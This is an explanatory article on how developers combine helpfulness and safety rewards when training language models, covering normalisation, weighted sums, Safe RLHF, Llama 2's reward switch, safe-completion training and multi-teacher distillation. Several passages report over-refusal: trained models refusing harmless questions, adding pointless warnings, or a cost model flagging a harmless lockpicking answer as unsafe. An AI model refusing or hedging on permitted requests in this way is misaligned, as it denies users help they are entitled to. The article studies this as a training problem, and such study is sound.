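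The divisor matters especially when values conflict. If the safest answers are the least helpful, the totals are close together, and GRPO divides by a small number. This enlarges small differences between totals, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that it also amplifies noise. Hu and colleagues trained AI agents with equal weights on completing the user's task and on resisting instructions an attacker had planted in their tools. For one 7-billion-parameter model, training on the plain sum lowered the success rate on an outside benchmark's ordinary tasks from 65% to 30%. With the same weights and the new divisor, the rate was 60%.

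### What a standard deviation is worth

Normalising removes the scores' arbitrary units but, with equal weights, assumes that a gain of one standard deviation in helpfulness is worth as much as a gain of one standard deviation in safety. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect divides each value's weight by the spread of its scores among the answers to that prompt, so a given difference in safety counts for more when the answers vary less in safety.

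Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe and three harmless answers get safety scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. After normalising, these become −1, 0 and 1. So would scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 on a prompt where one answer explains how to make a bomb. Noise in the reward model can then affect training as much as a serious danger does, and the learner may start adding pointless warnings if they happen to score slightly higher. Pass-or-fail rewards largely avoid this problem. Olaleye and colleagues note that in a group of four answers, such a reward's standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four get the same result.

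Dividing by a single standard deviation for all prompts would keep the cake scores close together, but that standard deviation would still depend on which prompts and answers were included. Adding more dangerous requests would increase the spread of the safety scores, which would reduce the effective weight of each safety point even though nobody's values had changed. The spread measures how much the sampled answers differ in score, but not how much harm those differences would do.

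Correlation between the scores complicates the weights further. For normalised scores, the covariance between the combined signal and the safety score is

w_S + w_H · ρ,

where w_S and w_H are the weights on safety and helpfulness and ρ is the correlation between their scores. With weights of 0.3 on safety and 0.7 on helpfulness and a correlation of −0.5, this is −0.05. The answers that training favours then tend to be slightly less safe than the others, even though safety has 30% of the weight. The sum still rewards safety when two answers are equally helpful, so a developer might accept this.

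Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that removes the correlations between rewards before adding them. When rewards rise and fall together, this method can turn the smaller weight negative. In a mathematics experiment, the method trained the model to format its answers worse, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### When compromise pleases neither side

In the painkiller example, both teachers give answer B a fairly high score. Suppose instead that a user asks for code that exploits a flaw in common office software and says it is for a security test at work. Answer A is working code. Answer B is an outline with some steps missing, too vague for most testers but still useful to a skilled attacker. Answer C is a refusal. Both teachers' scores are again illustrative and range from 0 to 10.

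| | A: working code | B: outline | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Safety score | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The weighted totals are 10w for A, 4 for B and 10(1 − w) for C. Whatever w is, either A or C scores at least 5, so B never has the highest total. Without a KL penalty, the learner always refuses (C) when w is below one half and always writes the code (A) when w is above it. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the learner gives all three responses some probability, but at equal weights B still gets only 16%, against 42% each for A and C.

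B is Pareto optimal among the three answers, since neither of the others is better on both values, but weighted sums can miss such answers. If we plot the answers with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, maximising a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge of the shape that encloses them all. Here B lies inside the line from A to C, so no weighting selects it. In the painkiller example, B lies outside that line, which is why a wide range of weights selects it. Normalising only shifts and stretches the axes, so it can't move B across the line.

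A defender of weighted sums can reply that B should lose, because tossing a coin between A and C gives an average of 5 on each value, which is better than B on both. This is a good reply if average scores are what matters, but each user would still get either a working exploit or nothing.

The reply also depends on how the scores are spaced. Taking the square root of every score leaves both rankings unchanged. But with equal weights, B now gets 2 and A and C each get 1.58, so B wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that only the rank order of scores from a reward model trained on comparisons can be trusted. If so, the data can't determine whether B lies inside the line.

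Filtering out conflicted answers doesn't prevent B from getting a negative signal either. *GD²PO* (2026) tests a modification of GDPO on conflicts between helpfulness and safety. In the strict version, as *SMOPD* (2026) describes it, training ignores any answer that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. With one copy of each answer to the painkiller question, this removes A and C and keeps B, which is above average on both rewards. With the exploit scores, it again keeps only B, but B's score of 4 on each reward is now below the average of 4.67, so its signal is negative.

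### Conflicting gradients

Training proceeds in small steps, each based on a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss fastest. The gradients for two values conflict when a step that makes the model better on one value makes it worse on the other.

In a model with only two parameters, the best small step for helpfulness might be in the direction (4, 1) and the best for safety in the direction (−1, 1). Their equal-weight average is (1.5, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of (1.5, 1) and (−1, 1) and adding the products gives the average step's effect on safety, which is −0.5, so safety gets worse. A step of (0, 1) would have improved both values.

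*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RACO for finding such steps. RACO needs no reward models. It calculates a separate DPO loss for each value directly from comparisons, then combines the gradients. It builds on an earlier method, CAGrad, which looks near the weighted average for the step that most improves whichever value would gain least. In the example, if the step may differ from the average by up to 40% of the average's length, CAGrad chooses about (0.99, 1.51), which improves both values.

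When the weights are unequal, CAGrad can lean too far towards the value with the smaller weight. The correction it adds is a mixture of the two gradients, and RACO caps each value's coefficient in that mixture at the value's stated weight.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on BeaverTails, in which people compared two answers to the same sensitive prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained four models of about 4 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 3, with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. One baseline, DPO Loss Weight, follows the plain weighted average of the gradients. The other, AMoPO, adapts the weights during training but still adds the losses together.

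Judge models scored the answers for each value, and the researchers plotted each method's frontier, the best combinations of the two scores it reached. RACO had the better frontier overall. On two of the four models, it was the only method that consistently improved both values together. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful.

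The researchers also had GPT-5.1 compare the answers and told it to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons against each baseline on each model. At 0.2, its win rate fell as low as 43%. RACO also has an extra setting that limits how far it may move from the average. Chen and colleagues tuned this setting separately for different models, which may explain some of RACO's advantage.

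RACO still depends on the weighted sum, so someone has to choose the weights. Chen and colleagues prove that any point where its training settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning that the weighted gradient there is zero. The method can still take a better route and reach a better stationary point.

### Setting the weight after training

Developers can postpone that choice by training a separate model for each value, as Shi and colleagues did when they multiplied the models' probabilities. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, combine the models' parameters instead. For each value, they train one model on the teachers' comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the labels reversed. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a "preference vector". They then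 multiply each of the two vectors by a coefficient and add the results to a base model. Developers can change the coefficients in seconds without retraining.

With a version of Llama 3.1, raising either coefficient raised the corresponding score smoothly. With both coefficients at 1, the model refused 10% of harmless factual questions, compared with 19% and 21% for two methods that use reward models and reinforcement learning. Human judges ranked it first for helpfulness but behind both other methods for harmlessness. Training took four hours, compared with 19 and 31 hours for the other methods.

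Liang and colleagues chose a coefficient of 1 by trying several on a validation set, and they call finding the best coefficients an open problem. High scores on both values are not enough to guide the choice. When they built the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the model's helpfulness score rose from 2.0 to 2.5 and its harmlessness score from 3.3 to 5.9, but it also refused 70% of the harmless questions.

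## Using caution as a limit on helpfulness

For the exploit code request, working code (A) scored 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the outline (B) scored 4 and 4, and the refusal (C) scored 0 and 10. No weighted sum selects the outline, because a high enough score on one value always makes up for a low score on the other. Developers can restrict this trade-off by treating caution as a limit on helpfulness.

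### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known method of this kind. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when asked for a single overall preference.

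The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harm rankings train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher numbers. Because rankings fix only differences between scores, Dai and colleagues add the safety labels to the loss to mark which costs are acceptable. For a pair in which the workers ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, the loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

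where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The last two terms push harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it, which makes zero the border between them.

Ideally, the learner would maximise R while keeping C at or below zero for every answer. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

average C + d ≤ 0,

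where d is a number they choose. Training alternates between two updates. One changes the learner to raise the average of R − λC, divided by 1 + λ to keep the steps a similar size. The other changes the multiplier λ:

log λ_new = log λ + αλ(average C + d),

where α sets the speed and the average covers recent answers. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When it is under the limit, λ falls and the learner can concentrate on helpfulness.

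Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, adding new attack prompts before the second and third rounds. The share of answers that workers labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges found the final model much more helpful than the original. The researchers then tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and high values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

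With a KL penalty, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for R − λC at one particular λ, so this advantage can't come from policies that a weighted sum is unable to reach. The algorithm finds that λ without a search, and it may also avoid putting too much weight on caution early or late in training.

### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose the developer of the exploit example requires an average safety score of at least 4. The outline just meets this requirement and scores 4 on helpfulness. But a learner that writes the working code 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time also averages 4 on safety, and it averages 6 on helpfulness. Maximizing helpfulness under this constraint therefore favors the mix over the outline, even though caution was meant to prevent such swings between a working exploit and nothing.

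Using the multiplier gives the same result. If cost is 4 minus the safety score, the costs are 4 for A (working code), 0 for B (the outline) and −6 for C (the refusal), and the learner's totals are 10 − 4λ, 4 and 6λ. Below λ = 1, A has the highest total, so the average cost goes over the limit and λ rises. Above λ = 1, C has the highest total and λ falls. Adding a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy barely raises the outline's share, as the learner then gives A, B and C 56%, 6% and 37% of the time. If the developer raises the required average safety score to 7, the best mix without a KL penalty becomes 30% working code and 70% refusals.

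The average also runs over prompts. If nine requests in ten are for cake recipes and every answer to them has a cost of −6, the learner can write the exploit every time someone asks and still average a cost of −5. The strictness of the limit therefore depends on both d and the prompts the developer trains on.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, two answers with costs of −10 and 5 satisfy the limit on average, although the second is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost was already under the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made it no safer, because the model already met that constraint.

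In Safe RLHF, the researchers set the limit by hand, requiring an average cost of at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the other two. The crowdworkers and the list of 14 categories had already determined what a cost of 0 meant.

### Firmer limits on the average

Some later methods make it more certain that the average stays within the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. The learner maximises

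average R − λ · max(average C − d, 0),

where d is now the highest average cost allowed. The penalty applies only when the average is over the limit. They prove that if no reward exceeds R_max in size, setting λ to at least R_max/ε keeps the best policy's average within ε of the limit. In practice they use a moderate λ chosen by experiment. In the exploit example, any λ above 1 gives the same 60–40 mix as before, and any λ below 1 gives working code every time. Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety on average and not for each answer.

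Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with a different weakness, which is that an average measured on a sample of answers may be lower than the true one. They train the learner against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost, then test it on prompts they have held back. The test calculates an upper bound,

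mean cost + t · (standard deviation of cost) / √m,

where m is the number of answers and t depends on the confidence required. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can keep the old one. The chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit is then at most a figure that the developer chooses, such as 10%.

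In 30 trials at that setting, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. The researchers also trained one model with each method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. It judged them more harmless 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time.

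The guarantee holds only if users' prompts resemble those in the test, and attackers have an incentive to write prompts that don't. It also still applies only to the average, so with a thousand answers and 90% confidence, a sample of 57% working exploits and 43% refusals would pass the test.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider the whole distribution of costs in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Ideally, the learner is no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given level of cost, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. If the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, the learner may write working code at most a third of the time. The limit is therefore looser when the reference policy gives costly responses more often.

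Dominance is hard to train for directly, so the method, called RAD, uses a substitute. It lines up the two policies' costs from lowest to highest, adds up the gaps wherever the learner's cost is lower, and requires the total to reach a chosen minimum. Places where the learner's cost is higher count as zero, so the paper acknowledges that a positive total doesn't prove dominance. The 60–40 mix has a total of 0.4 against the even reference policy because it refuses slightly more often, even though it also writes working code nearly twice as often.

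Developers can correct for this by giving more weight to the most harmful answers. If all the weight is on the worst half, the 60–40 mix has a total of zero. The researchers suggest that a medical service might choose stricter weights than a general assistant. In their experiments, RAD's models were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful, including on attack prompts from outside the training data.

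*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer, without changing the model's parameters. A developer can then change the trade-off without retraining.

### A limit on each answer

Peng and colleagues return to the requirement that Safe RLHF gave up, that every answer should be safe. They move the cut-off inside the average, so that the learner maximises

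average of [ R − λ · max(C, 0) ].

A very safe answer no longer earns credit that could offset an unsafe one. In each batch, the algorithm trains on helpfulness alone for answers within the limit and on helpfulness minus the penalty for the rest. λ never falls, and it keeps rising, up to a maximum, as long as unsafe answers appear.

With the same requirement of a safety score of 4, the totals in the exploit example are 10 − 4λ for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. B, the outline, has the highest total once λ is above 1.5. With λ = 3, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the learner gives the outline 98% of the time.

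The experiments compared this method with Safe RLHF on two small models. The table gives the percentage of answers that were safe according to Safe RLHF's cost model and according to GPT-4.

| Model and judge | Before training | Safe RLHF | Limit on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 44% | 91% | 96% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 24% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, cost model | 42% | 77% | 91% |
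| Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4 | 22% | 46% | 69% |

Average helpfulness scores rose slightly when the limit applied to each answer and fell slightly with Safe RLHF. The cost model that scored the answers had also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's lower safety figures are probably a better guide. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe, so the method was far from keeping every answer within the limit.

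When the limit applies to each answer, its exact position matters a great deal. If the developer requires a safety score of 5 instead of 4, the outline no longer meets the limit and, with a large enough λ, the learner always refuses. A one-point change on an invented scale then lowers helpfulness from 4 to 0.

Errors in the cost model also change which answers count as safe. Pandit and colleagues used two cost models to rate the same thousand answers from a Safe RLHF model. Safe RLHF's own cost model rated 94 safe, while theirs rated 786 safe, and human reviewers agreed about 714 of those. One answer that Safe RLHF's cost model rated unsafe told a novelist that picking a lock takes a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith.

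They blame this partly on the training loss. With k answers to a prompt, workers supply k safety labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, and each comparison pushes the worse answer's cost up even when both answers are safe. Their own cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels. But they label any content that could help a wrongdoer as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Even a perfectly accurate cost model would therefore put the full answer about painkiller doses over the limit when a nursing student asks.

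### Llama 2's switch

For the reinforcement learning of *Llama 2* in 2023, Meta had one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, each giving scores between 0 and 1. Instead of adding them, it used one score at a time:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

Meta then applied the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out scores near 0 and 1, and rescaled the results before subtracting the KL penalty.

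Meta decides whether to tag a prompt before anyone has looked at an answer, and in the exploit example the tag determines whether the outline or the refusal wins. Dividing the example's scores by ten puts them on Meta's scale. If the prompt is untagged, A gets its safety score of 0, while B and C get their helpfulness scores of 0.4 and 0, so the outline (B) wins. If it is tagged, all three get their safety scores of 0, 0.4 and 1, so the refusal (C) wins.

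The reward also jumps at the threshold. If an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, its reward is 0.149 at a safety score of 0.149 and 0.9 at a safety score of 0.151. After the logit step, the reward rises from about −1.7 to 2.2 for a difference in safety that could easily be noise. Above the threshold, the learner gains nothing from making the answer safer. An unhelpful answer loses reward when it becomes safe enough to cross the threshold. With a helpfulness score of 0.05, its reward falls from 0.149 to 0.05.

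Meta set its threshold for filtering unsafe answers at 0.15. On its safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. The other 45% would have received their helpfulness scores if their prompts had no tag. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe answers but also more safe ones, so choosing 0.15 involved a judgment about which mistake is worse.

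*SafeSearch* (2025), which trains AI agents that search the web, removes the reversal for unhelpful answers. On its safety prompts, an unsafe answer gets a fixed negative score, while a safe answer scores higher the more helpful it is. The score still jumps between unsafe and safe answers, but always in favor of the safe one. An AI judge decides whether an answer is safe, so if it labels the outline unsafe, the refusal scores higher.

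### Multiplying the scores or taking the lower one

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by multiplying the two scores or using the lower one. Either way, if one score is zero, the combined score is zero.

| | A: working code | B: outline | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness × safety | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Product after adding 10 to every score | 200 | 196 | 200 |
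| Lower score after adding 5 to helpfulness only | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Both rules choose the outline, and mixing A with C can't beat it because A and C each have a reward of zero. This works only if the developer combines the scores for each answer before averaging. If the developer averages first, a coin toss between A and C gets 5 on each value, and the product is 25, more than the outline's 16.

The last two rows of the table show what the rules assume. Multiplying the scores avoids the problem weighted sums have with units, because doubling every safety score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But multiplication needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores don't have. Taking the lower score makes a stronger assumption, that a 4 for helpfulness is as good as a 4 for safety.

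Yuan and colleagues used the product in OpenAI's safe-completion training. For each answer to a safety-related prompt, the reward is

r = h · s,

with both scores between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor ones. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for instance by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

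Without credit for indirect help, a blunt refusal to a would-be bomber would earn zero, the same as bomb-making instructions, and the learner would have no reason to prefer the refusal. The credit can also change which response scores higher in the exploit example. The outline's reward is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so a completely safe refusal beats it if the grader gives the refusal more than 0.16 for helpfulness. A refusal that offers to help fix the flaw might well score that high.

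Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) vetoes an answer only when s = 0. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 earns 0.5, more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.4. Greater helpfulness can therefore still make up for a minor violation, and the grader's scale determines how much is needed.

OpenAI tested the method in a controlled experiment and in a comparison of released models. The controlled experiment used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Automatic graders scored four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a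 scale from 1 to 4.

Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and general safety advice the second lowest. Ratings from human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, are better evidence. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53% of the time, and the other version's 30% of the time.

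GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completions, gave safer and more helpful answers than o3, which was trained to refuse. Its rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On prompts about biological risks, 15% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 43% of o3's. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's, and preferred GPT-5's for helpfulness by 56% to 32%. The two models also differ in design, training data and general ability, as Yuan and colleagues point out, so only the controlled experiment isolates the effect of the training method.

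OpenAI sets the limit by writing the policy behind s. For this purpose, it rewrote the part on illicit behaviour so that the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, but OpenAI still tells the model to refuse anyone who states a harmful aim, even if the information they want is general.

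### Different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Several recent methods sort prompts into categories and apply caution differently to each. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is safe and, when the prompt is harmless, not a refusal. All other answers get 0. A model therefore can't get full reward by refusing everything, but on harmful prompts a bare refusal gets as much as a thoughtful one. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 points for safety on harmful prompts. On prompts that are only sensitive, it gives 0.5 for safety and 1 for complying.

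Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, use a minimum. Their method, Beacon, gets scores for safety, utility and honesty from a public reward model. If the answer has the right format, its reward is

- the safety score, on a harmful prompt;
- min(safety, average of safety, utility and honesty), on a harmless prompt.

On harmless prompts, a high safety score isn't enough to earn a high reward, and the reward can't exceed the safety score, however high the utility score is. A refusal with perfect scores for safety and honesty but zero for utility gets 6.7 out of 10, while an answer that is perfect on all three gets 10.

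When the researchers removed only these category rules from Beacon, a version of Qwen3-8B refused 7.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 1.2%. Without Beacon's KL penalty, which applies only to harmless prompts, it refused 6.6%, so both parts help reduce refusals of safe prompts.

Beacon's minimum is weaker than taking the lower of helpfulness and safety, because a utility score of zero doesn't make the reward zero. If someone labels the exploit request harmless, working code gets 0, the outline gets at most 4, and the refusal gets (10 + honesty)/3. The refusal scores highest whenever it and the outline are equally honest. If someone labels the request harmful, only safety counts, and the refusal again scores highest.

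For prompts like this one, the person who labels them has as much influence as the person who sets a threshold. A request that could come from a tester or an attacker doesn't fit either label, "harmless" or "harmful". Under Self-ReSET's rule, if the grader accepts the outline as safe, only the outline earns a reward when the prompt is labeled "harmless", but a refusal earns the same reward when the prompt is labeled "harmful".

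## Sending each question to one teacher

Beacon and Self-ReSET use a prompt's label to decide how to score an answer. A developer can also use the label to choose the teacher, which is called routing. For example, questions about dinner go to the helpfulness teacher and requests for nerve gas go to the caution teacher, so no formula has to weigh one against the other. Developers mostly use routing to combine teachers with different skills, so most of the evidence concerns subjects like mathematics and coding, where the teachers' values don't conflict.

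### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

In 2026, many developers used routing as a late step in building large models and called it multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The teachers are language models. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gave a formula for MOPD in January. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists this way, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds similar designs in DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. The usual steps are as follows.

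1. The developer makes several copies of one model and trains each copy in one domain, such as mathematics or coding, often by reinforcement learning.
2. Another copy, the student, writes its own answer to a prompt.
3. The prompt's domain label selects a specialist. The specialist doesn't write an answer. It reads the student's and calculates, at each token, how probable it would have made each possible next token.
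4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities. It is on-policy when the student practises on answers it wrote itself, which lets it learn what to do after its own mistakes. The loss for an answer y to a prompt x is the average over its tokens of

KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_T(· | x, y₍<t₎) ),

where π is the student, T is the specialist assigned to x, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. This is the reverse KL divergence, the one with the learner first. Some developers calculate it over the whole vocabulary. Others look only at the token the student wrote and give it an advantage of log π_T − log π. Averaged over the student's own choices, this advantage equals minus the reverse KL.

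We can treat each answer to the painkiller question as a single token and assume the student gives A (the full answer), B (the careful, partial one) and C (the refusal) a third of the time each. If the caution teacher gets the question, the advantages are −2.81 for A, −0.17 for B and +0.74 for C. Training stops when the student matches the caution teacher's probabilities, with A at 2% and C at 70%, and the helpfulness teacher has no influence on this prompt.

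### Beam's two experts

Beam is a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from the company Reflection. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of just two teachers. The agentic expert specialised in coding, mathematics, science and tool use, and the alignment expert in conversation, safety and admitting what it doesn't know.

Reflection used human judgment before the merger, when it trained the alignment expert. Every two weeks, people rated fresh answers on nine attributes, including safety and correctness, and compared them with reference answers. Five people judged each pair, and Reflection averaged the ratings of the three who agreed most. It used these ratings to calibrate an AI judge, whose verdicts became the reward for helpfulness. So Reflection had already pooled people's opinions before it routed any questions, and had dropped the two most unusual opinions out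 of every five.

A person couldn't replace the specialist in step 3, because nobody can state a probability for each of Beam's roughly 152,000 possible tokens. But a developer can assign prompts to groups of people, train a specialist on each group's judgments, and have the specialists do the scoring. Researchers have also routed questions directly to people. The classifier in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) sends each question to an AI system by default, but to a human rater if the question matches one of a few patterns on which people do better. That classifier predicts who is more likely to be right, and there may be no right answer when a helpfulness teacher and a caution teacher disagree about values.

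For each type of prompt, Reflection set the probability that each expert would supervise an answer. The table shows most of its policy.

| Type of prompt | Agentic expert | Alignment expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, coding, search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use, mixed datasets | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following, long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, knowing when to abstain, safety | 0% | 100% |

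The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and for the mixed types the system picks a teacher at random for each answer. Because the loss is reverse KL, this random choice produces a logarithmic pool of the teachers' next-token probabilities, whereas mixing written examples would produce a linear pool. Beam's developers therefore routed some prompts to one teacher and pooled the teachers for others.

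The merged student roughly matched its teachers. On the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 67.1% to the agentic expert's 62.2%, and on another coding test, DeepSWE, it scored 40.2% to the expert's 43.4%. On a test of reasoning over long documents, where both experts had taught, the student scored 78.7%, the agentic expert 66.3% and the alignment expert 78.0%. These results are not due to MOPD alone, because the student had first trained on both experts' data and on answers the experts wrote. Reflection found that this earlier stage alone left a gap, which MOPD then closed.

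Caution transferred less completely. During reinforcement learning, the alignment expert's rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During MOPD, the student's rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 4.4%, and its rate of answering harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The student was less cautious than the expert that supervised every safety prompt, possibly because all prompts update the same parameters, so training in one domain affects behavior in another. On Reflection's own tests, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

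Reflection also looked for "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one expert or the other according to surface cues in the prompt. It put hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. But the models sometimes didn't respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment expert's behaviour. A student might therefore not show that behaviour when a question about doses comes up during a coding task.

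### How strongly each teacher counts

Routing assigns each prompt to one teacher, but the teachers still compete because they all change the same student. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this competition in Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, using specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following at each size. In the first training batch, the instruction-following teacher's advantages were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as those of all the teachers together, while the mathematics teacher's were about half as spread out. For the 4-billion-parameter student, instruction-following prompts supplied 94% of the combined gradient at the start of training. With answers limited to about 16,000 tokens, routing did not improve mathematics performance at any size. At every size, the best student taught by a single specialist on all prompts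 did at least as well as the routed student.

The remedy, Domain-Normalized MOPD, multiplies each domain's advantages by

(standard deviation over all domains) / (standard deviation within the domain),

kept between 0.25 and 4. GDPO also divides by a spread, but it subtracts the mean first. Here the mean stays, so a token the teacher favours never turns into one the training discourages. At the 16,000-token limit, the change raised the average score on six benchmarks by 1.17 to 2.36 percentage points.

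Most of the gain came from reducing the influence of the instruction-following teacher, whose multiplier was at its minimum of 0.25 in most batches. Fixed weights of 2 for mathematics, 1 for coding and 0.25 for instruction following did about as well at the two larger model sizes. For the 9-billion-parameter model, ordinary imitation of the specialists' written answers scored higher, at 62.6% against 59.6%, but the two methods used different amounts of text and computing power.

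Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, found the opposite imbalance with the same three domains. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that contributed to the gradient, and the student learned it worst. The results differ at least partly because the two groups averaged the loss differently. Gao and colleagues averaged over tokens, which gives longer answers more weight. Li and colleagues averaged within each answer first, which removes the effect of length but leaves the effect of spread. Gao and colleagues' student initially recovered 35.6% of the specialists' gains. This rose to 83.4% after they balanced the tokens, gave more weight to domains where the student lagged, and refreshed outdated feedback. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, average the loss separately for each teacher, so the weights don't depend on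 answer length or dataset size.

Both imbalances could affect caution. Beam's loss averages over tokens, so a refusal of 100 tokens contributes a thousandth as many terms as a coding session of 100,000. This may be another reason its student lost some of the alignment expert's caution. Spread can instead increase the influence of a teacher that assigns extreme probabilities. If the caution teacher lowers the probability of A from 0.02 to 0.0001 and moves the difference to refusal, the standard deviation of its advantages for the even student rises from 1.5 to 4.0, and its feedback has more effect on the shared parameters. Normalising would cancel much of that effect. Neither the spread nor the cancellation depends on how much caution ought to count.

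### Where the student starts

A specialist can give feedback only on what the student writes, so the student's first attempts affect what it can learn. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) merged five specialists (in medicine, law, finance, instruction following and tool use) into one student. A 4-billion-parameter student that started from the model all five had branched from recovered 42.8% of their average gain. On the tool-use test, it improved only from 5.3% to 7.9%, while the tool-use specialist scored 66.7%.

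Training the student briefly on the specialists' written answers before MOPD raised the recovery to 59.0%. Kim and colleagues did better by starting from the average of the specialists' parameters. They checked each domain every 25 updates, and where the student had recovered 60% of the gain or less, they moved its parameters further in that specialist's direction. This recovered 86.9% overall and brought tool use to 69.3%. The student's starting score poorly predicted its final score. On tool use, the student trained on written answers started ahead of one made by merging parameters but finished behind it.

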